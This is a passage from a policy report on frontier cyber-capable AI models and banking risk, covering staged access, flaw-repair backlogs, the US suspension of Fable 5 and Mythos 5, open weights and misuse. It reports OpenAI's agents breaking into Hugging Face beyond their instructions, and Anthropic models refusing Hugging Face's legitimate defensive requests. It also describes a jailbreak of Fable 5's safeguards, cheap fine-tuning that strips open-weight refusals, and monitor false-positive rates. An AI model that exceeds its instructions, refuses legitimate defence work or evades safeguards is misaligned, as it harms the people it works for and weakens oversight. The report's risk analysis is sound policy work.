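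A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a commercial contract does not guarantee acceptance. An approved bank may use Daybreak only for internal security work, not in services for its customers. It needs explicit authorisation to test systems it doesn't own, so a bank that rents its core software needs the supplier's permission to test it.

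### The argument in five premises

The case for restricting a hacking model at first, then widening access, rests on five premises:

1. Attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere during the restricted period.
2. The early recipients are mainly defenders.
3. They can find and repair enough flaws in that time.
4. Access does not leak to other people.
5. The decision to take the next step depends on evidence.

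If attackers already have the ability, the restriction mainly holds back defenders. If defenders can't fix flaws quickly, giving them a head start only delays the danger. The last premise matters because a developer could otherwise widen access on a commercial schedule, regardless of what the first group found.

### How long attackers have to wait

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the first premise for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at turning flaws into working attacks.

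Mozilla's experience gives Anthropic's argument some support. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have put different amounts of effort into the two searches, and it didn't use a rival's model in either. AISI's tests did include a rival's model. By mid-May, GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's mainline models, had matched Mythos Preview's April result on the institute's simulated company network.

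Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so attackers could not necessarily use the same ability freely. Still, Anthropic alone could not decide how long the restricted period lasted, because the head start also depended on OpenAI's safeguards and on every other developer that caught up. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

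Open-weight models set a firmer limit because people who download them can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability, and AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If those lags are counted from the launch of Glasswing, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's forecast for rival developers runs from December 2026 to June 2027.

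The lag could be longer for a restricted model than for the past models on which it was measured, because competitors cannot easily distil a model they cannot access. It also varies by task, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's uneven results in AISI's tests showed. Defenders would be unwise to count on any extra time. In an open letter of 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described only "a limited window" for action, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*.

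### Who gets in first

Glasswing's members fit the second premise well. Most write or maintain software that many others use, and Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Astra's alpha testers are harder to assess because OpenAI withheld their names. The US government attacks foreign networks as well as defending its own, so "defender" describes only part of what it does.

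A rule that favours known defenders can still exclude a defender in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused. Forlini reports that it turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI accepts that Astra may make similar mistakes. In *Path to Astra*, it warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and could interrupt even long tasks unrelated to security.

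The fourth premise has already failed at least once. A few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos, according to *OpenAI just released its answer to Claude Mythos* (Bonifield, 2026). This is less serious than the theft of weights, because the developer can close the account, but the intruder can still use any flaws or working attacks they have already found.

Developers try to limit leaks by controlling where and how people use the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI verifies a customer's security setup and accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole an API key would also need to send requests from one of those addresses. These controls do less to stop an approved employee from misusing the model at the office.

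More members also mean more places where a leak can start. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. The 1% is only illustrative, and later members might be more or less careful than the first, but security checks have to improve as a programme grows to keep the total risk steady.

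### Whether defenders can repair the flaws in time

The third premise concerns speed. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws at the start of the restricted period and repair them at a constant rate. The share still unrepaired after t days is:

e^(−t/T)

After 120 days, about the length of Epoch AI's lag, an organisation that takes 60 days on average to repair a flaw still has 14% of its flaws left, while one that takes 180 days has 51% left. A head start of fixed length therefore helps an organisation much more if it repairs quickly. Even the 14% could be enough for an attacker, who may need only one flaw to get in.

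Anthropic publishes figures on its search for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches.

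The share of reported flaws with a patch thus doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. With an average of roughly 2,980 flaws waiting, the repair rate implies:

T ≈ 2,980 × 164 / 532 ≈ 920 days

The 532 is the number of patches added between the two dates. The table applies 532 and the two illustrative values to the shortest and longest lags above.

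| Average repair time | Unrepaired after 120 days | Unrepaired after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 14% | 3% |
| 180 days | 51% | 31% |
| 920 days, from Anthropic's open-source counts | 88% | 80% |

The estimate of 920 days is crude and probably too high. Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. But if maintainers had made three times as many fixes as Anthropic knew of, the average would still be about 250 days, and 62% of the flaws would remain unfixed after 120 days.

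Anthropic's May report gave a much more encouraging average of two weeks to patch a serious bug. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious bugs the company had reported to them, so the average presumably covers only those 75 and leaves out the slower fixes. Anthropic explained that many reports were still within the usual 90 days allowed before publication. It also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

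Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's records in September and found other reasons for caution (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

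Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain in detail. Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. As a partial solution, Anthropic's ledger lists a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. This can prove that Anthropic recorded a finding by a certain date, but not that the finding is serious.

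Companies that own their code have done better than volunteers at fixing flaws. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by the time of Anthropic's May report. In three weeks, business customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. A bank can repair the programs it wrote but has to wait for others to fix the open-source components inside them. A published patch protects the bank only after the bank installs it, and models can now help attackers work out the flaw from the patch.

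The third premise therefore holds best for organisations with engineers who can change their own code. Volunteer-run software projects mainly lack people to check and fix the flaws that models find. By November Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which 94% proved real. The records of unreported flaws would be valuable to attackers if stolen.

### What decides the next step

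OpenAI made wider access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities depend on how the model performed with the alpha testers. It said it would expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. OpenAI gave no number for this condition, so outsiders cannot tell when the model has met it.

Three months later, organisations with only Blue approval still got Astra with its normal safeguards. OpenAI may have been waiting for better evidence, as the argument for staging requires, or a temporary restriction may have been turning into a permanent one. The rule for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter, and users need Red approval and have to switch it on for each request.

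The rest of the Astra launch was closer to a gradual rollout. Ordinary subscribers got access days after the first organisations, which left little time to discover misuse, and a lack of computing capacity would have justified the same delay. Even that short delay frustrated users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to them and promised broader access soon, TechRadar reported.

Anthropic set a different condition. In May it said it would release models of this class generally once it had developed "far stronger safeguards", because no company's safeguards were yet strong enough. The condition did not depend on how many flaws defenders had repaired. Fable 5.1 went on general sale less than five months after Glasswing began, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

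Anthropic's order of priorities makes sense if the safeguards work, since a model that refuses to attack software does little to make unrepaired flaws more dangerous. But it means that release does not depend on whether Glasswing has given defenders the head start it was meant to provide. If the safeguards fail, the number of repairs matters again. A firmer policy would require both working safeguards and repairs, for example by delaying general release until owners had patched a set share of confirmed critical flaws. Under such a rule, however, a few slow maintainers could hold up a release while competitors went ahead.

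### Unequal access

Staged release deliberately gives the first group an advantage and leaves everyone else worse off. The ESRB says frontier hacking models widen three asymmetries in finance: between jurisdictions, between attackers and defenders, and between large and small institutions.

The asymmetry between jurisdictions comes mainly from differences in access. JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview on the first day. The nine UK banks had OpenAI's model by the time Miller reported on them eight weeks later. EU institutions also got access late and only in some member states, and Anthropic then withdrew that access. The ESRB concludes that EU institutions can't assume early access to future models either.

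The repair formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If the restricted period lasts 120 days and a bank joins 60 days late, it has half as long to repair its own code. With an average repair time of 60 days, 37% of its flaws remain at the end of the period instead of 14%. With an average of 180 days, 72% remain instead of 51%. The late bank still benefits when an early member fixes software that both use, so the delay mainly affects programs that only the bank can examine.

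Staged release is supposed to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, but the ESRB expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term. Models lower the cost of an attack, so more people can carry one out. Even with access to a better model, a bank still has to test each change, keep its services running, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. The ESRB expects the defensive benefits to outweigh the offensive ones eventually.

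Fixed costs, such as security tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators, burden small institutions most. If a basic programme cost €5 million a year, it would be 0.05% of revenue for a bank that takes in €10 billion, but 5% for one that takes in €100 million. In the mildest of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals concentrate on smaller banks, non-bank lenders and crypto firms, and the larger system keeps working.

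SecurityBrief UK suggests that large financial institutions in OpenAI's programme could also help shape the rules for AI security tools before the tools become common. Rules that suit a bank with hundreds of security engineers may not suit a bank with only a few.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the gap in resources. On the day it launched Astra, it committed $1 billion to a programme for organisations that can't afford its security tools, including community banks, water utilities and local governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. A small bank that runs mostly bought-in software may gain more if its supplier gets early access, because the supplier can repair the product for all its customers. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry security schemes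 so that institutions can use these models together.

### Wider early access

Anthropic itself makes a strong case for giving more organisations early access. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced hacking tools for defence. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, at most 0.2% of that number. If open-weight models catch up within months, most defenders will face the new attacks without having used the new tools. A narrow programme can also push defenders towards models that no developer monitors for misuse, as happened at Hugging Face.

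Wider access would help most where new members can act on what they find. A bank with its own engineers, or a company that supplies software to hundreds of banks, can repair the flaws it finds without waiting for a volunteer. Wider access would also let institutions in more countries prepare early, so the head start would depend less on where the developer is based.

One argument against expanding the group is that leaks become harder to prevent as it grows. Another is that a larger group would overload the people who repair the flaws. If 200 organisations search the same open-source library, they will find many of the same flaws and send its maintainers duplicate reports. Maintainers already fix only three flaws for every 21 that Anthropic reports. They would fall further behind, and more people would know about the unrepaired flaws.

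These objections apply much more to mass searches of shared software than to a bank examining its own code. A developer could therefore admit more banks and suppliers while limiting what they search, coordinating reports on shared software and paying people to make the repairs. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the fixes. It also said it was discussing with others how to expand the review and patching of open-source code. The November backlog suggests that repair capacity had not yet caught up.

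## Withdrawing a model, and releases that cannot be withdrawn

A release is reversible if the developer can end outsiders' access to the model and nobody keeps a working copy. Reversing a release stops only future use, so a customer whose account closes still has every answer and program the model has already produced and every software flaw it has found.

| Event | Who can run the model afterwards | Can the developer reverse it? |
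|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Only the developer, for a time | Yes, by restoring access |
| Permanent retirement | Only the developer, if it keeps the weights | In principle, but customers can't count on it |
| Restriction to certain users | The developer and approved users | Yes, by widening the group |
| Publication of weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | No |

Governments as well as developers can have a model suspended or restricted. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

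### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, as do their 5.1 successors. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

At 5.21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. The order took effect immediately,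 and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model had been on sale for three days before it was withdrawn, and by Anthropic's dates it was unavailable for nearly 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds that period down in its title.

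### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, so most of what is known about the reason comes from the company. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government issued the directive after learning of their report.

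Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and said that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

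The two sides also differed over what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Requests to find flaws in a program can fall within this margin, although defenders make them every day. A bypass that unlocks only such requests gives an attacker little. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much more serious, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

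The comparison with other models is the strongest part of Anthropic's reply, because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it. But it covers only the behaviour in that report. Because the model behind the safeguards was the same as Mythos 5, a government could reasonably worry that people who had found one way past them would find a better one. This worry does not explain why the order depended on nationality. The order did not cover American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works just as well, and it cut off foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair.

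Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### How the models came back

Anthropic did not publish a formal list of conditions for the models' return, but it described a new classifier, developed with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

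The company also promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale to rate how severe jailbreaks are. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale could help a bank predict which jailbreaks might lead to a withdrawal, but only if the government used it too.

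For now, such decisions are hard to predict. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that there is no set process for approving frontier models.

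Mythos 5 returned sooner than Fable 5, but to fewer users. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, so the ESRB's description of Mythos as suspended for all customers no longer applied to them. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Access to both models was restored, according to a short update on 1 July, which did not specify whether this included every partner.

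### What customers lost

Customers had no notice of the suspension. The suspension probably did limited damage, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Suspending a model that companies had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services before it returned to customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Under an order like this one, a New York bank with such controls could have kept the model for its American staff, while a bank in Frankfurt would have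 lost it for nearly everyone.

### When withdrawal is worth the disruption

The power to withdraw a model protects the public if the model is dangerous, but it leaves people who depend on the model exposed. In a simple comparison, an immediate withdrawal is worthwhile if:

p × h > c

Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents, beyond what attackers can already do with other models, exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would cause $100 million of additional harm a day, and the interruption costs $2 million a day. Withdrawal prevents an expected $5 million of harm a day, so it is worth the cost. If attackers could do 90% of the same damage with another model, the expected benefit would fall to $500,000 a day, which is less than the cost.

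Anthropic in effect claimed, based on its tests, that h was close to zero for the behaviour in the Amazon report. The value of withdrawing one company's model also falls as other companies catch up. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* noted that Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a top US model on key cybersecurity benchmarks. Meanwhile, c rises as more organisations build the model into their work. A developer could still switch off a widely used model as easily as a new one, but a government would have much more reason to hesitate.

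Advance notice does not resolve the conflict, because attackers could exploit the flaw during the thirty days given to customers to prepare. Withdrawing only the dangerous function is more promising. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked all security-related requests on the first evening and left other uses available while it trained the new classifier. This would have inconvenienced programmers but had little effect on a bank using the model to read customer letters.

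### A bank whose fraud model disappears

Suppose a bank processes two million payments a day, and conventional software flags 1% of them as possible fraud. A frontier model reads these 20,000 alerts and clears 90%, which leaves 2,000 for staff. Each alert takes an analyst six minutes, so one analyst can handle 70 in a seven-hour day, and the bank's 40 analysts can handle 2,800.

If a suspension lasts 19 days and staff work every day, the results are:

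| Arrangement | Alerts for staff each day | Analysts needed | Backlog after 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,000 | 29 | None |
| Fallback model that clears 80% | 4,000 | 58 | 22,800 |
| No model | 20,000 | 286 | 326,800 |

The bank can't find another 246 trained analysts over a weekend. Without a fallback, it has to delay thousands of legitimate payments or let more fraud through. It can limit the damage by deciding beforehand which alerts to check by hand, such as those on large payments to new recipients, and which payments to release with only conventional checks.

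A fallback model reduces the shortage, but the bank needs to test it first. A risk score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another, and instructions written for the first may work badly with the second. To estimate the share of fraud that the fallback catches, the bank needs roughly this many past cases of confirmed fraud:

n ≈ 1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

Here r is the expected share caught, e is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. To measure a catch rate of about 95% to within two percentage points, the bank needs about 456 fraud cases. If 2% of alerts are real fraud, it would find that many in about 23,000 past alerts, little more than one day's supply. A bank with good records and a working connection to the fallback could run this test quickly. The test would have to use old alerts, because customers may take weeks to report a fraud.

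The choice of fallback depends on what the bank is preparing for. Another Anthropic model would have worked in June, because the order covered only two models, but it would not help if Anthropic lost its whole service. A model from a rival American developer would still be available if Anthropic failed, but perhaps not under a broader US restriction. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would keep working in either case, but the bank would have to maintain it all year for an emergency that may never happen.

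The bank also has to retest the original model when it returns, because it may come back with a stricter classifier. That classifier could misclassify an alert that quotes a phishing email as a hacking request, and might send it to a weaker model. Some of the bank's decisions would then come from a model it had not approved for the job.

A bank can ask for a contract that gives it immediate notice of a suspension, a refund, a substitute at the same price and the right to take its instructions and records elsewhere. But a supplier cannot promise to disobey a government order. A bank that buys fraud-detection software may also have no contract with the developer of the model inside it, so it needs the software company to have a fallback.

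Supplier failures are common enough to justify this planning. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), a Hungarian report on a European Central Bank study, attributes about a fifth of major bank incidents between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 to external providers. Sweden's financial regulator linked 48.7% of serious IT incidents at financial firms to outside suppliers, according to Realtid's *FI*. The Swedish figure covers more types of firm and may use a looser test of a supplier's involvement. Neither figure shows how many incidents involved AI models. The Swedish regulator also found that some important outsourced services had complex contracts, inadequate controls and suppliers that would be hard to replace. UK Finance notes that UK authorities expect firms to manage areas including third parties and recovery.

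### Planned retirement

Retiring a model causes the same problems as suspending it, but the bank usually knows the date in advance, as with OpenAI's planned removal of GPT-5.5-Cyber. With enough notice, a bank can run the old and new models side by side and investigate cases where their outputs differ. Because the old model won't return, the bank needs a permanent replacement rather than a temporary fallback.

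Retiring a model costs a bank more when approval is slow, because the bank has less time to use the model. If a developer offers a model for 18 months and the bank takes six months to approve it, the bank can use it for 12. If moving to a successor takes another six months, the bank spends half of its 12 months of use on the move. A bank can reduce this work by keeping a permanent set of test cases and writing software that lets it change models without rebuilding everything else.

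Developers have good reasons to retire old models. Each one occupies chips that could serve a newer model, and old models may have weaker safeguards against misuse, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed. But once a model is withdrawn, a bank may be unable to rerun a disputed decision to find out why it blocked a customer's payment.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

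A hosted model has safeguards both in its weights and in the systems around it. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without either. Refusals come from the weights, which further training can change. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations with information up to July 2025, describes the cost and effort of such changes as minimal.

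The earlier rule of thumb for training compute shows why. Suppose someone fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 10 million tokens of examples in which it answers harmful requests. This takes about:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations

That is about one three-millionth of the computation in the original training run. The amount of text needed is a guess, but even a hundred times as much would take little computation compared with creating the model. The person would still need enough hardware to hold a very large model.

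Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. A bank that adapts an open model to its fraud cases therefore needs to retest the model's refusals and behavior as well as its accuracy.

A developer can delete a model's weights from its website, but not from other people's computers. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9% delete it on request, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can publish it again. Releasing a safer version has the same limitation, because attackers have no reason to switch to it.

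### The Bank of England's concern

The Bank of England said in its November 2026 stability report that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank is concerned that malicious users could find it easier to obtain and exploit advanced AI, because open-weight models may cost less to run than proprietary ones and their safeguards are easier to disable or remove.

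The claim about safeguards is well supported, because it follows from how the models work. The effect of lower costs is less certain, because cheaper models help both a criminal who wants to try thousands of attacks and a small bank that wants to search its own software for flaws. Open models trail the frontier by several months, which gives banks some time to prepare but does not reduce what attackers can do once an open model has caught up.

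### The case for open weights

The Fable 5 suspension is a strong argument for open weights. It would not have affected a bank running its own copy of an open model on 12 June. Such a bank can also keep using its copy after the developer changes or retires the model.

Financial authorities worry about dependence as well as misuse. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk. Milliken and Seers reported that the Bank of England urged financial institutions not to rely on a single provider of critical software after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Open weights can reduce this dependence, and they matter more to countries without leading developers. Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain more control over its AI.

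Owning a copy doesn't make a bank fully independent. V4-Pro's weights alone would fill the memory of about 12 chips with 140 gigabytes each. A bank that rents those chips from an American cloud company has replaced one foreign supplier with another. A government could also forbid banks to use a Chinese model, and regulated banks would then have to stop using their copies, even though the copies would still run.

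Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. Researchers can study how it works internally, test it without the developer's permission and repeat one another's experiments. A bank can rerun an old decision on the same version of the model. But weights are much harder to understand than ordinary program code, and publishing them does not reveal the training data, so a backdoor could go undetected through years of public inspection.

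The wider economic benefits of open-weight models are plausible but hard to measure. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but acknowledges that little research has measured the effect of open-weight models.

### Between open and closed

As a compromise, a developer can sell access to a model first and publish its weights later. The delay gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, and gives defenders time to repair software the model could attack. By the repair formula used earlier for staged release, an organisation that takes 60 days on average to repair a flaw would have 0.2% of its known flaws left after a year, and one that takes 180 days would have 13%. At the roughly 920-day average implied by Anthropic's open-source figures, 67% would remain.

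Delaying publication by a year would therefore protect well-run organisations much better than volunteer projects, and only against flaws they already knew about. It would do little against a model that can help design a pathogen unless governments used the time to improve medical defences. It would also achieve less if a competitor published a similar model in the meantime. Delayed publication would let a bank keep using an older model, but would not protect it from losing access to the newest one.

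The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system, in which developers would publish a model's weights only after showing that release is safe enough. The tests would need to cover the model with its safeguards trained away, because some users will remove them. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2025, when it promised to test an open-weight model against its Preparedness Framework and then delayed the release over safety concerns. But no common standard binds developers. The Centre contrasts Anthropic, which kept Claude Opus 4 closed and flagged a possible risk of weapons misuse, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous.

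Another possibility is escrow, in which an independent custodian holds the weights and gives approved customers access if the developer goes bankrupt or retires the model. This could let customers keep using the model without making the weights public. It would not have helped foreign banks in June, because a custodian in the United States would have had to follow the same order, and the order might have prevented Anthropic from sending the weights to a custodian abroad. Each additional holder of the weights is also another target for thieves.

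A bank may not need a frontier model for routine fraud checks. Developers could publish smaller models that read and classify text well but have little hacking ability, and keep the most dangerous models on their own servers. This would give banks an independent fallback with much less risk to others. It works less well for a bank that wants an open model to repair its software, because a model that can find flaws in the bank's code can also find them in everyone else's.

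## Misuse after release

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. That person may be a paying customer, a thief with a customer's password or someone who has downloaded the weights. Misuse differs from an accident, in which nobody intends the harm, as when a bank's coding agent makes a mistake in a payment program that sends money to the wrong accounts. It also differs from cases where an agent exceeds its instructions and does something harmful that the person directing it did not want, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

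A bank under attack may be unable to tell whether an agent is following a criminal's orders or has left its test environment. But the two cases call for different preventive measures. Identity checks and account bans can stop criminals, while an honest user's agent needs limits on the systems it can reach.

### When the agent chooses the victim

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal customer records from any bank with weak defences. The agent examines hundreds of banks and breaks into one the criminal has never heard of. This is still misuse, because the criminal intended the theft and left the choice of bank to the agent.

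If the criminal had limited the agent to banks and it also disabled a hospital's network, the theft would be misuse, but the agent would have exceeded its instructions by disabling the network. The criminal could still be to blame for both harms because they set the agent loose on other people's computers. The terms describe how a harm came about, not who is responsible for it.

Cases where the user gives a vague goal are harder to classify. If someone tells an agent to make money and it starts stealing, whether this is misuse depends on what the user knew. It becomes misuse when the user sees the thefts and lets the agent continue, because the user has then adopted theft as an aim. The agent's records may be the only evidence of when the user found out.

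### What the developer can see and stop

| Route to the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, attacker's own account | Requests, answers and account details | It can block requests, close the account and warn victims |
| Hosted model, stolen account | The same activity, under a real customer's name | It can close the account, which also cuts off the customer |
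| Open-weight model on the attacker's computers | Nothing | Nothing |

Even with a hosted model, the developer has to recognise an attack among many similar requests from legitimate security staff. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The developer has to investigate before it bans anyone, and the attackers can keep working in the meantime.

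A stolen account also gives the attacker someone else's good reputation and budget. In October and early November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents searching for the credentials of commercial AI models. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026). A bank that pays for a model therefore needs to guard its keys and check its bill for unexplained use.

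Someone who uses an open-weight model can sometimes be traced. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to the models on its own servers, where it can see requests. An attacker who runs a downloaded copy on rented computers leaves records with the cloud company. An attacker with enough hardware to run the model themselves can avoid using either company's servers.

### The shrinking patch window

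The patch window is the time an institution takes to repair a software flaw after its discovery. Banks could tolerate long patch windows because specialists needed a long time both to find a serious flaw and to turn it into an attack on a particular bank.

The ESRB expects frontier models to remove much of this delay. These models find flaws faster, including in systems that people considered thoroughly tested, and can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. This undermines the usual practice of repairing the worst flaws first, because the minor ones left for later may together let an attacker in.

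A published repair also reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out how to attack computers that still run the old version. Skilled people could always do this, but models do it faster. The ESRB reports that current models can shorten the process to well under a day, and that the time between a flaw's first exploitation and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours.

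If a bank takes R days to install a patch after its publication and attackers take E days to build a working attack from it, the bank is exposed for:

R − E days, if R is greater than E

A bank that needs 14 days to repair a flaw is safe from attackers who need 21 days to exploit it. If attackers need only six hours, the same bank is exposed for 13.75 days, and halving its repair time still leaves it exposed for 6.75 days. For some critical systems, the ESRB foresees "unpatchable time windows", in which no bank could develop, test and install a repair before attackers were ready. The bank would then have to restrict access to the system or accept the risk.

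Hurried repairs can also cause outages. Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage after full testing. The chance of at least one outage is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If shorter tests raise the risk to 1% per patch, the chance of an outage rises to 87%. If the bank keeps its full tests but has to install three times as many patches, the chance is 45%.

A threefold rise in a single month is realistic. Microsoft patched 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to monthly summaries from CrowdStrike, a US security company. These counts do not show that AI caused the rise. Attackers were already exploiting two of the July flaws when the patches came out. The Record, a security news site, also noted an increase in patches and reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned about organisations that fail to keep pace.

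The ESRB acknowledges there is little data on how these models perform in real attacks. Its claim that patches expose flaws is well founded, because attackers were using patches to find flaws before AI. Its timeframe of hours is less certain, because it comes from reports of what the models can do.

### Three hypothetical scenarios

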